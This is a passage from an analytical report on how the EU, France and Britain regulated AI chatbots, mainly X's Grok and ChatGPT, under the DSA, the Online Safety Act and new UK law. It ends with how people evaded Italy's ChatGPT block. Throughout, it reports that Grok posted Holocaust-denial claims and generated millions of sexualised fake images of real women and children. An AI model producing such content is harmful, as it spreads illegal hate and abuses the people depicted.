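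The timing makes it hard to give Poland much of the credit. The Commission could have started in July if insults and antisemitism had been enough, but it acted within weeks of the scandal over sexual images. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) presents the case as a response to nude images of women and children, and Gawkowski's comments that day were about those images too. The letter may still have drawn the Commission's attention to Grok earlier, and the proceedings are broad enough to include hateful posts.

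### France's reports to prosecutors and Arcom

French ministers mostly used criminal law. In November 2025 Grok told a user in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass executions. Holocaust deniers often make this false claim, and denying the Holocaust is a crime in France.

Several ministers, including Roland Lescure, reported the posts to prosecutors under a law that requires officials to flag suspected crimes. Prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X, according to Storyboard18's *France steps up action against Elon Musk's Grok after Holocaust denial claims*. They had opened that investigation in January 2025 over fears that foreign powers could exploit X's algorithm.

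The ministers may also have reported Grok's posts to Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online platforms, but this is less certain. The news aggregator Particle.news reported in *France Adds Musk's Grok Posts to Cybercrime Probe Over Holocaust Denial Claims* that the authorities had notified the digital regulator. A referral by two rights groups, LDH and SOS Racisme, is better documented. Their *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025) announced a joint criminal complaint, a report to Pharos (the police portal for illegal online content) and a referral to Arcom.

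The ministers did contact Arcom on 2 January 2026, but about Grok's pictures. They reported sexual deepfakes to prosecutors and Pharos under Article 40 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, hoping to get the content removed immediately. They separately asked Arcom to check whether X had met its duties under the DSA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content*.

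Reuters' *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors* (2026) quotes the ministers calling the material "manifestly illegal". If they were right, notices about it would easily pass the test in Article 16. A host could recognise a fake nude of a real person without a detailed legal examination, whereas Berlin's complaint about data transfers was far less simple.

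Arcom responded publicly on 15 January. It warned that X would be liable if it failed to act on reports of such images and told victims to complain to Arcom if X mishandled their reports, according to MLex's *X warned by French media regulator on Grok's sexualized images* (2026). Arcom could do little more on its own, because X has its EU base in Ireland and the Commission supervises it as a very large platform.

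The prosecutors had stronger powers. On 3 February they had X's French offices searched, with Europol present, and summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (2026). On 6 May they opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge of the case. They asked the judges to bring preliminary charges against Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp. and xAI.

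A second statement from the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) lists nine groups of suspected offences, including Holocaust denial "facilitated" by Grok and the distribution of sexual deepfakes without consent. Most of the others concern X more generally, such as how it collects and protects personal data. The search and the summonses therefore can't be attributed to the ministers' reports about Grok alone, although the prosecutors said that the whole case began with reports to the justice system.

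## What must a very large service do about its chatbot under EU law?

Under the DSA's strictest rules, a very large platform or search engine must work out what harm it could cause and reduce the danger without waiting for a complaint, whereas French prosecutors are looking for crimes already committed. The DSA duties apply to Grok because X has built it into a network with 115 million monthly users in the EU. From January 2027 they will also apply to ChatGPT.

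### Assessing and reducing the risks

Article 34 of the DSA requires the company to identify and assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. The article lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of children
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to minors, public health or people's physical and mental well-being

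The company must judge how severe and how likely each risk is. It must examine the service's design, "related systems" such as its algorithms, and how people might misuse the service.

Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The article gives examples, including redesigning a feature, testing algorithms and labelling realistic fakes, but the company chooses which measures to take. X could have made Grok refuse to edit photos of real people, or paid testers before the launch to try to make it undress someone in a photo, though the DSA does not specifically require either step. The Commission judges afterwards whether the company did enough.

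Besides its yearly assessment, the company must assess the risks before it launches any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Grok posted millions of images within two weeks of getting its photo-editing feature, and an assessment the following summer would have come too late to protect the people in them. The DSA does not define "critical impact", so the company itself first decides whether a new function needs an assessment before launch.

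An outside auditor must check the company's compliance every year, at the company's expense. The company must give approved researchers access to data. It must publish its risk report within three months of receiving the audit, but may leave out confidential passages. Outsiders therefore may not learn how the company assessed a risk until long after it wrote the assessment.

### How a case proceeds

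A case usually has four stages:

1. The Commission sends a request for information. A company that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover.
2. It opens formal proceedings and names the breaches it suspects. National regulators can then no longer pursue the company under the DSA for those suspected breaches.
3. It sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators.
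4. It takes a decision. If it confirms a breach, it can order the company to end it and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission can also settle all or part of a case by accepting binding commitments. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

The Commission can order interim measures against a company before an investigation ends if users face an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence so far points to a breach. The threat of such an order can be enough to make a company act. On 22 April 2024, the Commission announced that it intended to use this power over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that rewarded people for watching. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promises binding. These dates come from the Commission's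 public list of its DSA cases.

The Commission has not publicly used interim measures over Grok. When it opened the case, it said it might do so "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". Twelve days earlier, X had said that it had stopped Grok's account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing, which probably made it harder to argue urgency.

### The case over Grok

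Before the image scandal, on 19 September 2025, the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about Grok's antisemitic posts that summer, according to the Commission's full announcement, reproduced by IT-Online. The request came ten weeks after Poland's letter, so the letter is somewhat more likely to have had an effect than the opening date of the proceedings suggests, though the Commission could also have read about the posts in the news.

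The formal proceedings of 26 January 2026 concern two suspected failures:

- X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. The Commission named illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
- X may not have carried out a special risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before launching the functions that were likely to have a critical impact.

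On the same day, the Commission widened its older case about X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. X had recently announced that it would switch to one based on Grok. The case could affect what every X user reads, including people who never talk to the chatbot.

The Commission has to show that X neglected a risk it should have taken seriously. It does not have to prove that any particular picture was illegal, which makes its task easier because the published estimates of Grok's output can't be broken down into photos of real people and invented faces.

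The case is about Grok "in the X service". If X loses, it may have to change the chatbot on the social network but not on the separate app and website. Whether those must change too depends on how broadly the Commission interprets the phrase "related systems".

### Why X's risk reports never mentioned Grok

Suzanne Vergnolle, whose study of the case is forthcoming, read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. X could defend this only if Grok fell outside the service it had to assess. Vergnolle examined Grok's legal and technical links to X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. X should have assessed it in either case.

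Her argument is very strong for the Grok account. Users prompted it on X, it replied on X, and the pictures spread there. Even if Grok were a wholly separate product, Article 34 would still apply because it also covers risks from how people use the platform, and people were using X to publish fake nudes.

X had offered Grok in various forms since 2024, and xAI had added "spicy mode" in summer 2025. X might argue that photo editing, which arrived only at the end of December 2025, came too late for its earlier reports. But a very large service must also assess a risky function before launch, even if the launch falls between two annual reports. It is not publicly known whether X sent the Commission such an assessment in confidence.

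Vergnolle also criticises what the reports did cover. X treated the protection of minors mainly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the network. Those measures don't protect a child whose photo a stranger alters, since that child may never have used X. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item", because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle adds that, according to internal documents reported in the press, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, X will find it hard to argue that its precautions were proportionate to the risk.

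The Commission's recent cases suggest that it would not accept X's silence about Grok. It fined the shopping platform Temu partly for relying on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. It also provisionally called an assessment by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence about children under 13. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reads these cases as requiring assessments to be based on evidence and specific to the service. The review comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tough enforcement, but the cases support its reading. A company that never assessed its chatbot would seem to be in a weaker position than one that assessed a risk badly.

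Vergnolle wants the Commission to punish X and also to define clearly what counts as a related system. Without that definition, she argues, a platform can leave an awkward product out of its report by deciding that the product isn't a related system.

### Ten months without findings

The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no step in the Grok case after the opening. The investigation was still running when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. The Commission has therefore gone more than ten months without publicly announcing preliminary findings or a decision.

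The same list makes it possible to compare the pace of the main cases.

| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, over checkmarks, adverts and researchers' data | December 2023 | After 7 months | €120 million fine after almost 24 months |
| TikTok's first case | February 2024 | After 15 months | Commitments on part of it after 21 months |
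| AliExpress | March 2024 | After 15 months | Commitments on part of it after 15 months; €550 million fine after 28 |
| Facebook and Instagram | April 2024 | After 18 months | No decision |
| Temu | October 2024 | After 9 months | €200 million fine after 19 months |
| Pornhub | May 2025 | After 10 months | No decision |
| X, over Grok | January 2026 | None after 10 months | No decision |

By these standards, the Grok case isn't unusually slow. It has already taken longer to reach preliminary findings than the first X case and the Temu case, but the AliExpress, TikTok and Meta cases all took longer. Some issues take longer still, such as scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, on which the Commission published findings on 3 December 2026 in proceedings it had opened in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services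 Act* (2026).

Still, the Commission had promised to investigate Grok "as a matter of priority", and the table shows little sign of that priority. If it now moved at the pace of the Temu case, which also concerned a poor risk assessment, it would reach a decision around August 2027, or in January 2028 at the pace of the first X case. Grok's image tools may have changed many times by then.

The first X case may also make the Commission look faster than it usually is on such questions. The part that ended in a fine concerned things outsiders could largely check, such as what a blue checkmark meant. The parts about illegal posts and the recommender system, which are much more like the Grok case, are still undecided after almost three years.

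In February 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for X under the GDPR's one-stop shop, opened a separate inquiry into X's Irish company over Grok's sexual images. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, it is examining whether the company had a legal basis for using people's data, followed the GDPR's basic principles, built privacy protection into the product and assessed the impact on people's privacy beforehand. The last question resembles the European Commission's, but the GDPR duty applies however many users a service has. No outcome seems to be public.

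### What happened after the €120 million fine

The only DSA fine on X so far, issued on 5 December 2025, was for three breaches unrelated to Grok. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists them: X sold blue checkmarks in a way that misled people about who was verified, kept an inadequate public database of its adverts, and blocked researchers from public data. The fine's aftermath still gives some idea of what a decision on Grok might lead to.

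A decision can take months to change the service. In July 2026, seven months after the fine, the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing two of the breaches. X promised a better search function and faster responses in its advert database. It also agreed to process researchers' applications faster, give them free access to public data and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from collecting that data automatically. X has six months to make these changes, so they are due in January 2027, more than three years after the case began. An outside audit will follow.

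The national regulators on the European Board for Digital Services judged X's action plan insufficient as a whole, finding the proposed changes only partly adequate and the audit arrangements too weak, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Board's opinion was not binding, and the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

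Even this modest result could matter for Grok, because the groups that counted its images in January 2026 had to collect posts from X, and freer access to public data would make such counts easier to repeat. Researchers could then check whether new safeguards work, rather than rely on X's claims.

X and Musk have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. These are the first challenges to a DSA penalty to reach that court. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join both cases on their side. In the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), an American official accused the Commission of trying to regulate companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, as Cook and Chan reported.

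X seems to be present in the EU, since it has an Irish company and 115 million monthly users there. The Commission also doesn't seem to reserve its largest fines for American companies. AliExpress and Temu, which Peers (2026) lists among the Chinese services under the DSA's strictest rules, both received larger fines than X.

The American objection about corporate structure is more serious. The Commission held Musk liable together with X's companies and said the fine could be based on the turnover of everything he ultimately controls. The US government argues that this ignores the legal separation between a company and its owner, and brings in American businesses unconnected to X.

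The court's answer could greatly affect the Grok case, because the maximum fine is six per cent of turnover and X's own turnover is far less than that of all Musk's companies, which include SpaceX and Tesla. If the court rejects the Commission's approach, the largest possible fine over Grok might shrink before the Commission has reached its findings.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

Grok came under the DSA's strictest rules through X. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*, a Commission official said in 2023 that a future AI law was more likely to cover systems like ChatGPT. The official expected the DSA to matter only where a company combined such a system with a very large service such as Google, Bing or YouTube.

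OpenAI then added web search to ChatGPT. In October 2025 it reported that the search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The threshold for designation is 45 million, about a tenth of the EU population. The Commission hoped to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August. By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million users, more than the 119 million of Microsoft's Bing, which had been designated since 2023.

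ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to people's questions, "including by searching the web", according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Article 3(j) of the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search in principle all websites on any subject and returns results in any format, so a written answer with links can qualify just as a list of links can.

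The Commission gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the stricter DSA rules that follow from ChatGPT's designation, so OpenAI did not yet have to comply with them in early December 2026. News outlets gave earlier deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, put it at the end of November, and PPC Land at the end of December. OpenAI was already subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines, and the designation does not mean that the Commission has found anything wrong with ChatGPT.

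OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT might spread illegal content or affect elections, children and mental health, and reduce those risks. Because it began showing adverts to some European users in August 2026, it will also need a public advert database; X got into trouble over its own. Outside researchers will gain a right to request data, which could help them study which news sites ChatGPT cites or leaves out.

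### How much of ChatGPT do the rules cover?

The 159.1 million figure counts users of ChatGPT's search function, only part of its European audience, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, such as a request to rewrite an email or an hours-long talk about a divorce.

The designation does not appear to separate search from chat, but earlier cases suggest that it may not cover every function equally. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages, and WhatsApp because of its public Channels. OpenAI could similarly argue that the strict rules apply only when ChatGPT searches the web.

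Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may be a "related system" of the search function, in which case OpenAI must assess the chat function's risks too. They add that even a narrower reading would allow some scrutiny of the underlying model, since its training and design affect which sources it selects and how it presents them. The Commission has said that the designation gives it power to investigate ChatGPT's functions and "any related system", but has not said whether ordinary chat is a related system. In early November, it had still not published the text of the designation decision.

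### Is the classification right?

Supporters say the law should look at what a service does for people. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that a functional reading of the definition is legally required and urgently needed. People can now make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine, and leaving it outside the definition would have given it lighter duties than Bing, even though ChatGPT has a larger audience.

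Critics reasonably point out that a traditional search engine finds and ranks pages that other people wrote, while ChatGPT writes its own answers. Stanciuc notes that this raises questions about how to assess the risks of those answers. A regulator can check how highly Google ranks a false article, but if ChatGPT invents a false claim, there may be no article or ranking to examine.

The classification may also be incomplete. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a mixture of a search engine and an online platform, and that both are kinds of hosting service. If the Commission accepted this, people could also send OpenAI notices under Article 16.

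The Commission's decision supports AGCOM's view of DeepSeek in its dispute with the AGCM. It does not refute the AGCM's objection that such a chatbot often answers without searching, as ChatGPT also does.

The Commission seems right that ChatGPT is a search engine when it searches the web, because the definition depends on what a service allows people to do, not on what they do most often. The classification is a much less convincing way to supervise ChatGPT's other uses. Some of the most worrying uses of a chatbot, such as a depressed teenager's long conversation with it, may never involve a web search. Whether the DSA's strictest rules cover that conversation depends on the meaning of "related system". The treatment of Grok's separate app may depend on the same phrase, so OpenAI would also learn from a clear definition in the Grok case how much of ChatGPT it has to assess.

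## Why could Britain's regulator investigate X but not the standalone Grok?

The EU has yet to decide how far its strictest rules cover private conversations with chatbots. In Britain, Ofcom has already had to accept that the Online Safety Act does not cover many such conversations. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, but designed it mainly for social networks and search engines.

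### Three kinds of service

The Act covers user-to-user services, where people share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) places a chatbot outside all three categories if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Many chatbots don't meet all three conditions, but even then the Act may cover only some of what they produce.

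User-to-user and search services must assess the risk of illegal content and act against it. This duty covers content that another user may encounter on a user-to-user service, or that people may encounter in or through search results. A service that only publishes pornography has a much lighter duty, essentially to keep children out with effective age checks.

Suppose someone gives Grok a photo of a colleague and gets back an illegal fake nude.

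| Where the picture appears | Do the duties on illegal content apply? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| In Grok's public reply on X | Yes, because other users can see it | X must assess the risk of such pictures, take proportionate steps to keep them from users, and quickly remove any it learns about |
| In the Grok app, for one user only | No, because no other user can encounter it and it isn't a search result | If the picture is pornographic, xAI must check users' ages, but this Act doesn't require it to stop an adult from making the picture |
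| In an app that also searches the web | Yes if the app finds the picture online; generally no if the app draws it without searching | The provider must reduce the risk of illegal search results |

Web search therefore makes less difference to the Act's coverage than one might expect. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts that it reliably brings even the pictures a chatbot finds within the Act's scope. The Act defines search results as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user", and a chatbot may search without being asked to. That reading seems strict, since the user's question still prompts the search, but a provider could argue it in court.

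Rei-Anderson also questions a broader claim that Ofcom made in November 2024. Ofcom suggested that when a service lets people build chatbots and offer them to others, the Act covers anything those chatbots produce. But a private conversation with one of these chatbots still has only one human reader. The wording of the Act seems to support Rei-Anderson on this point.

The law is stricter on the user in the example. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The gap in the Act concerns the company whose tool makes the image.

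### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026, when fake nudes from Grok were spreading on the platform, and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

Ofcom set out to examine whether X had assessed the risks to its users, including before making significant changes to the service, and whether it had done enough to keep illegal images away from them and take those images down. It also looked at whether X protected children from pornography. Ofcom judges whether a platform's precautions are good enough and does not order it to delete particular posts, so a finding against X would not depend on any one picture.

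When X restricted Grok's account in mid-January, Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the case open because X might already have broken the law. Ofcom began sending X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the case.

On 3 February Ofcom announced that it was not investigating xAI and was "currently unable" to investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. It was still demanding answers from xAI and considering a case about whether Grok's age checks kept children away from pornography, so Digital Policy Alert (2026) slightly overstates the announcement in summarising it as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Such a case could protect children who use the app but would do little for the people whose photos others had altered.

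Two weeks later Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X. Its researchers would use accounts and devices Ofcom controlled during February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). The audit let Ofcom check X's assurances for itself. None of the Southeast Asian governments seems to have publicly made such a check. Ofcom's next substantial update on the case, in October, did not include the audit's results.

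In May, X promised Ofcom that it would better handle reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that those commitments are separate from the Grok investigation.

### The age-check flaw

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, including how X handles reports and complaints about it. In the same update, published in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom also said that users who had not proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, see pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age gate. After Ofcom raised the problem, X immediately changed its system to restrict this material consistently for unverified accounts.

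Ofcom found the flaw while investigating the Grok scandal, but said it arose only under specific conditions and was "not directly related" to the reports about access to Grok that had prompted the case. X's repair therefore made the network safer for children but did not show whether Grok could still undress people in images.

After the repair, Ofcom stopped assessing whether X had broken its duties to protect children. It made no finding and may return to the question if new information emerges. This was a sensible use of its time, because the fake nudes were the reason for the investigation. But it means X currently faces no penalty for a weakness that Ofcom discovered.

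Ofcom promised another update by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by 8 December. Almost eleven months after opening the case "as a matter of the highest priority", it had not announced a provisional decision. It must issue one and give X a full opportunity to respond before it can find X in breach.

### What a finding could cost X

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also order a company to take specific steps to comply or to repair the harm it caused.

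A court-ordered block is one of the Act's "business disruption measures". The court can also order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, which would put pressure on the company but leave the site open to users.

Ofcom calls the standard for a block a "high bar". It must first follow a set legal process, and the court may order a block only if doing so is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom is also wary of the effect on free expression. Blocking X would deprive its British users of news, conversation and political argument unrelated to Grok.

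X's changes in January probably made Ofcom's case even harder to prove, because Ofcom would have to show that X's safeguards still fell short. Ofcom does seem willing to use the power against some services. By January it had warned the provider of a suicide forum that it was ready to apply to a court soon after the forum's chance to respond to a provisional decision.

### Why the privacy regulator can reach xAI

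The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation on 3 February, the day Ofcom explained why it could not pursue xAI over the images. The investigation covers both X and xAI because data protection law applies to whoever handles personal data, whether or not users can see each other's content. A photo of an identifiable woman is personal data, and altering it in a private app still uses that data.

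According to Ofcom, the Commissioner's Office is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they used personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. The case could therefore cover the standalone app and the work xAI did before anyone used Grok. No outcome seems to be public.

Rei-Anderson cites this investigation as a reason not to rush into extending the Online Safety Act. The argument is good when applied to fake nudes of real people, but weaker for other illegal material. A sexual image of an invented child is also illegal in Britain, yet the image itself may contain nobody's personal data. Data protection law is also not an obvious remedy when a chatbot encourages someone to kill themselves.

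### Parliament's choice between a crime and a regulation

According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), the government promised on 16 February 2026 to move quickly to bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. It proposed to do this by giving ministers the power to amend the Act through regulations.

The House of Lords wanted a tougher law and voted on 18 March to criminalise developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains. The main advocate was Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online.

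The House of Commons rejected the proposal on 14 April. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, argued in the debate that regulation was more proportionate than criminal law and would apply to companies abroad (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). She added that the Lords' version would have missed online AI toys and image generators that make fake nudes. This was a serious weakness, since peers were debating the proposal only weeks after the Grok scandal.

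Another MP objected that the government's plan focused on removing illegal content instead of requiring companies to design safer products from the start. She compared the plan to waiting for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. She also wanted the law to cover addictive and manipulative design, which may harm a child without producing anything illegal.

Two days later Kidron told the Lords that the government had given her "process, not action", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She complained that the planned regulations would not cover enforcement or redress, leaving parents with nowhere to go for help. Lord Hanson, for the government, replied that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable method.

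The final text addresses part of Kidron's complaint. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the regulations can give Ofcom its usual powers to investigate and fine, and can require providers to handle reports and complaints. But they do not have to do either, and the new power does not guarantee an independent body to take up an individual family's case. The Act includes the progress report that the government offered in place of the Lords' amendments, which suggests that the new crime was dropped.

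### What is already in force

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. Its power over chatbots took effect that day but requires nothing of providers until ministers make regulations.

| Measure | Status on 8 December 2026 | What it means for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent | In force since 6 February | Applies to the person who uses the chatbot |
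| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | In force since 29 April | No new duties until ministers make regulations |
| Company liability for crimes that senior managers commit in their role | In force since 29 June | Could make an AI company guilty alongside its manager |
| Crimes of making or supplying nudification tools, and an offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse images | Passed in April; unclear whether in force | Aimed at specialised tools and models |
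| Duties on illegal content for all standalone chatbots | Proposed | Regulations due in 2027 |

Unusually, the offence covering specialised models applies to the model itself and not only to a website or app. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes models that produce highly realistic abuse images, often with the likeness of real children.

The Act also introduces a 48-hour deadline for taking down intimate images and makes individuals criminally liable if they fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Like X's reliance on user reports in Malaysia, these measures help only after an image has been created.

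Britain is also preparing to ban under-16s from social media. A minister told MPs in November that the ban would cover services that use an algorithm and let users interact and post material (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). On that description, a chatbot that talks to one child in private would also fall outside the ban.

### The December consultation

On 8 December the government opened a public consultation on how to use its new power. The consultation is about how to close the gap, not whether to, and it proposes a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). It runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The government must also give Parliament the progress report by 31 December 2026.

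As well as chatbots like Grok, the proposals cover generators of images, video and audio, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the department in charge. Providers would have to assess how their services might produce illegal content and reduce that risk. In the example of the colleague's photo, xAI would have duties over the picture even if only one person saw it.

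Rei-Anderson had warned in February that simply adding chatbots to the Act might not work. The Act requires social networks to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which makes little sense for a picture that never leaves a private chat. It also does not define "algorithm", so it is unclear whether the required risk assessments would have to cover the model itself.

Ministers could use the new power to solve this problem. They can set different duties for how companies design and operate different AI services, and can exempt some kinds of service. But they can use the power only against illegal content and serious crimes, and cannot change the Act's definition of harm. A chatbot that makes a teenager dependent on it without saying anything illegal would probably remain outside these duties.

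Privacy will be harder to protect. A provider can reduce some risks by training its model to refuse certain requests or by automatically checking pictures before showing them. But if Ofcom expected companies to catch every illegal exchange, they might have to monitor millions of private conversations. Rei-Anderson raises this danger, and the government's case for reform makes it difficult to avoid, because the government stresses in its press release that chatbots talk to people in private, often for hours, where regulators struggle to see the harm.

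New duties would also depend on the same enforcement system, under which Ofcom has spent most of a year investigating X. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult on its policies, gather solid evidence, respect human rights law and hear from companies before it decides. Smith argues that such delays come with any law that leaves so much of the detail to a regulator. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) says the original Act should be fully in operation by mid-2027, more than three and a half years after Parliament passed it. If the chatbot rules also need new codes and guidance, Ofcom may not be able to enforce them until well after the regulations pass.

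## Do blocks keep people from using a chatbot, and what do they cost?

In Britain a block is a last resort that needs a court's approval. Other governments have blocked chatbots much faster, but the evidence of what happened next is incomplete. Economists have studied Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT closely and disagree about its cost. The evidence for DeepSeek and Grok consists of a few app statistics and a lot of anecdotes.

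### How people get around a block

Every visitor to a website has an IP address, which usually reveals the country they are in. OpenAI blocked users in Italy by refusing connections from Italian addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by sending a person's traffic through a computer in another country, such as France, so that OpenAI sees a French address.

An internet provider's filter blocks the connection before it reaches the chatbot. A VPN usually gets around this too, because the provider sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN.

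| Kind of block | Whom it stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoblocking by the provider | People who appear to be in the country | A VPN, or another company's product that uses the same model |
| Filtering by internet companies | Their customers | A VPN, or the chatbot inside another service, such as Grok in X |
| Removal from app stores | People who don't have the app yet | Copies already on phones, and the website |
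| Block on an account or post | Readers in the country | The chatbot's private chat window and separate app |

Removing an app from stores mainly affects new users. When DeepSeek was removed from the Italian stores in January 2025, people who had already downloaded it could apparently keep using it, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. South Korea's privacy regulator knew its download pause had the same gap. It advised people who already had the app not to enter personal information, according to the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

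Blocking individual posts is less effective against a chatbot than against a newspaper. Someone in Turkey who couldn't see one of Grok's 50 blocked posts could privately ask Grok the question that prompted it and might get a similar answer, unless xAI had since changed the chatbot.

People can also use a blocked chatbot's underlying technology through other companies' products. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout ChatGPT's suspension.

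Models with open weights are the hardest to block, because people can run a DeepSeek model at home and a hosting company abroad can offer one on its own website. A home copy sends nothing to China, so it needn't worry a privacy regulator. But if a government objects to what the model writes, a home copy lets people avoid the block completely. Grok-1's published weights would not have helped anyone make fake nudes during the Southeast Asian blocks, because that model produces only text.

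### How many Italians got around the suspension?

Nobody knows whether blocks keep people from using a chatbot, but many people in Italy looked for a way around the suspension of ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses trends in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the suspension. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after it began, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point scale. The gap averaged about 21 points over the week and faded within days.

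Kreitmeir and Raschky take this to mean that people searched for a way in and found one. But they could not get daily figures for actual VPN use, and some people may have given up.

They also looked at Tor, a network that hides people's addresses by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers. The number of ordinary Tor users barely changed, but use of "bridges", which are unlisted entry points, rose by about 9%. They suggest people chose bridges to avoid being blocked from ChatGPT. This is doubtful, because a bridge hides where someone enters Tor, and OpenAI would see only where the traffic leaves it. A bridge could help someone whose office network blocked Tor, but the rise may have had little to do with ChatGPT.

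There is better evidence that the suspension kept some people from using ChatGPT. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used measures of AI-written text and found signs that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the suspension. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so the block probably worked best in offices, where people mostly used ChatGPT for ordinary work, and worst at home.

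### What did it cost programmers?

Economists used the suspension as a natural experiment. A new tool's effects are hard to isolate because people who choose to use it differ from those who don't, but Italy lost ChatGPT all at once and almost without warning. The economists used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare how programmers' work changed in Italy and in nearby countries over the same days.

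Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported the most dramatic result, a 50% fall in output. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), in which they reached a very different conclusion. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025) and disagree with the 2024 paper.

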